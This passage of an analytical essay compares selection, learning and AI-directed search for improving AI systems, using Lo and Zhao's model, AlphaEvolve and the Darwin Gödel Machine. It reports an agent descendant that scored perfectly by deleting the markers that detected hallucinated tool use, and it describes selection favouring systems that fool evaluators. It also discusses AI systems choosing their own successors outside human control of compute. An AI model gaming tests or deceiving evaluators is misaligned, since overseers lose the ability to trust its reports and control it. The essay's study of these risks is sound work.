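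| Lost growth still remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian selection is slow mostly because the best type starts out rare. It takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to a substantial share of the population.

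The ranking has a condition. Let Δ be the well-adapted type's advantage in growth per generation, measured as a logarithm. Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than

1 − e^(−Δ)

of the gap per generation. In the example Δ is 0.081, so the threshold is 7.8%. With learning at 1% per generation, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to eliminate 99% of the lost growth, compared with 145 for selection alone. Searching among variants always improves on the same learning without search, but each extra variant helps less. With five variants, the time falls from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and with 20 it falls only to about 3.7. If each variant costs 5% as much as a generation of learning, the cheapest choice in the example is five.

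These results support Yudkowsky's claim about speed. They also show learning displacing selection, because the well-adapted type loses its advantage as the learners approach the best behaviour. But this happens because all the learners move towards the same target. As with the four AI systems, design leaves few differences for selection to act on when the designers converge.

The Darwinian case also involves only one-step selection. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so selection could never produce the best type if the population didn't contain it from the start. A comparison with cumulative selection would probably make natural evolution look even slower. But every variant in their model moves towards the target, whereas real redesigns can make things worse.

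They also don't change learning ability, the reach of each variant, the number of variants or the evaluator between generations. An AI that became better at improving itself would adapt faster than any of their figures suggest.

### Selection as a check on bad designers

The evaluator may also reward the wrong behaviour. The agents in Lo and Zhao's model then approach that behaviour as quickly as they would the right one, and their true loss of growth never disappears.

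The population as a whole recovers, because the rare type that behaves correctly eventually outgrows the misled agents. Recovery is slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is to choose the first action 60% of the time, and the evaluator rewards choosing it 55% of the time. The correct type's advantage is then about 0.5% per generation, and it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the evaluator instead rewards choosing the first action 59% of the time, the correct type needs more than 40,000 generations.

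Selection is useful here because growth depends on what works in the environment. In this model, the correct behaviour is by definition the one that leaves the most descendants, which may not be the behaviour people want from AI systems. When fooling evaluators earns a system more computing power, as in Harris's example, selection favours deception, and waiting for selection to correct the designers' mistakes would make matters worse.

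### Search by variation and selection today

Developers already combine design with selection. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses AI to write changes to programs, then tests them and builds on those that work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, as Lo and Zhao describe it, consists of AI agents that rewrite their own code, test each new version and pass on the changes that work. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin version uses tests instead.

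An AI proposes each change in these systems for a reason, so the variants aren't random mutations. But if it could predict perfectly which change would work, it would need only one proposal. A more capable AI should need fewer attempts at the same problem, but it may also tackle harder problems that require more.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, after a very large-scale search. By its own account, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time, sharing findings and building on promising results. They reached the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 checking it in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The agents were looking for a proof, not designing a successor, and proofs are unusually easy to evaluate because software can check every step.

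Tests of AI agents are easier to cheat. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers used to detect hallucinated tool use, where an agent reports using a tool that it never ran. The test was automatic, with no human judge, and Harris accepts that his remedy would not prevent agents from exploiting such tests. Any later agent that inherited the change would have kept the advantage until somebody noticed.

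In April 2026, Harris judged that AI systems had a substantial and growing role in designing the next generation, but people still controlled the computing resources and so decided which successors to run. This human control fits the comparison with domestication that Boudry and Friederich prefer. If AI systems began to choose which successors to run, intelligent agents would still be directing the process, but a program could get computing time without being useful to people.
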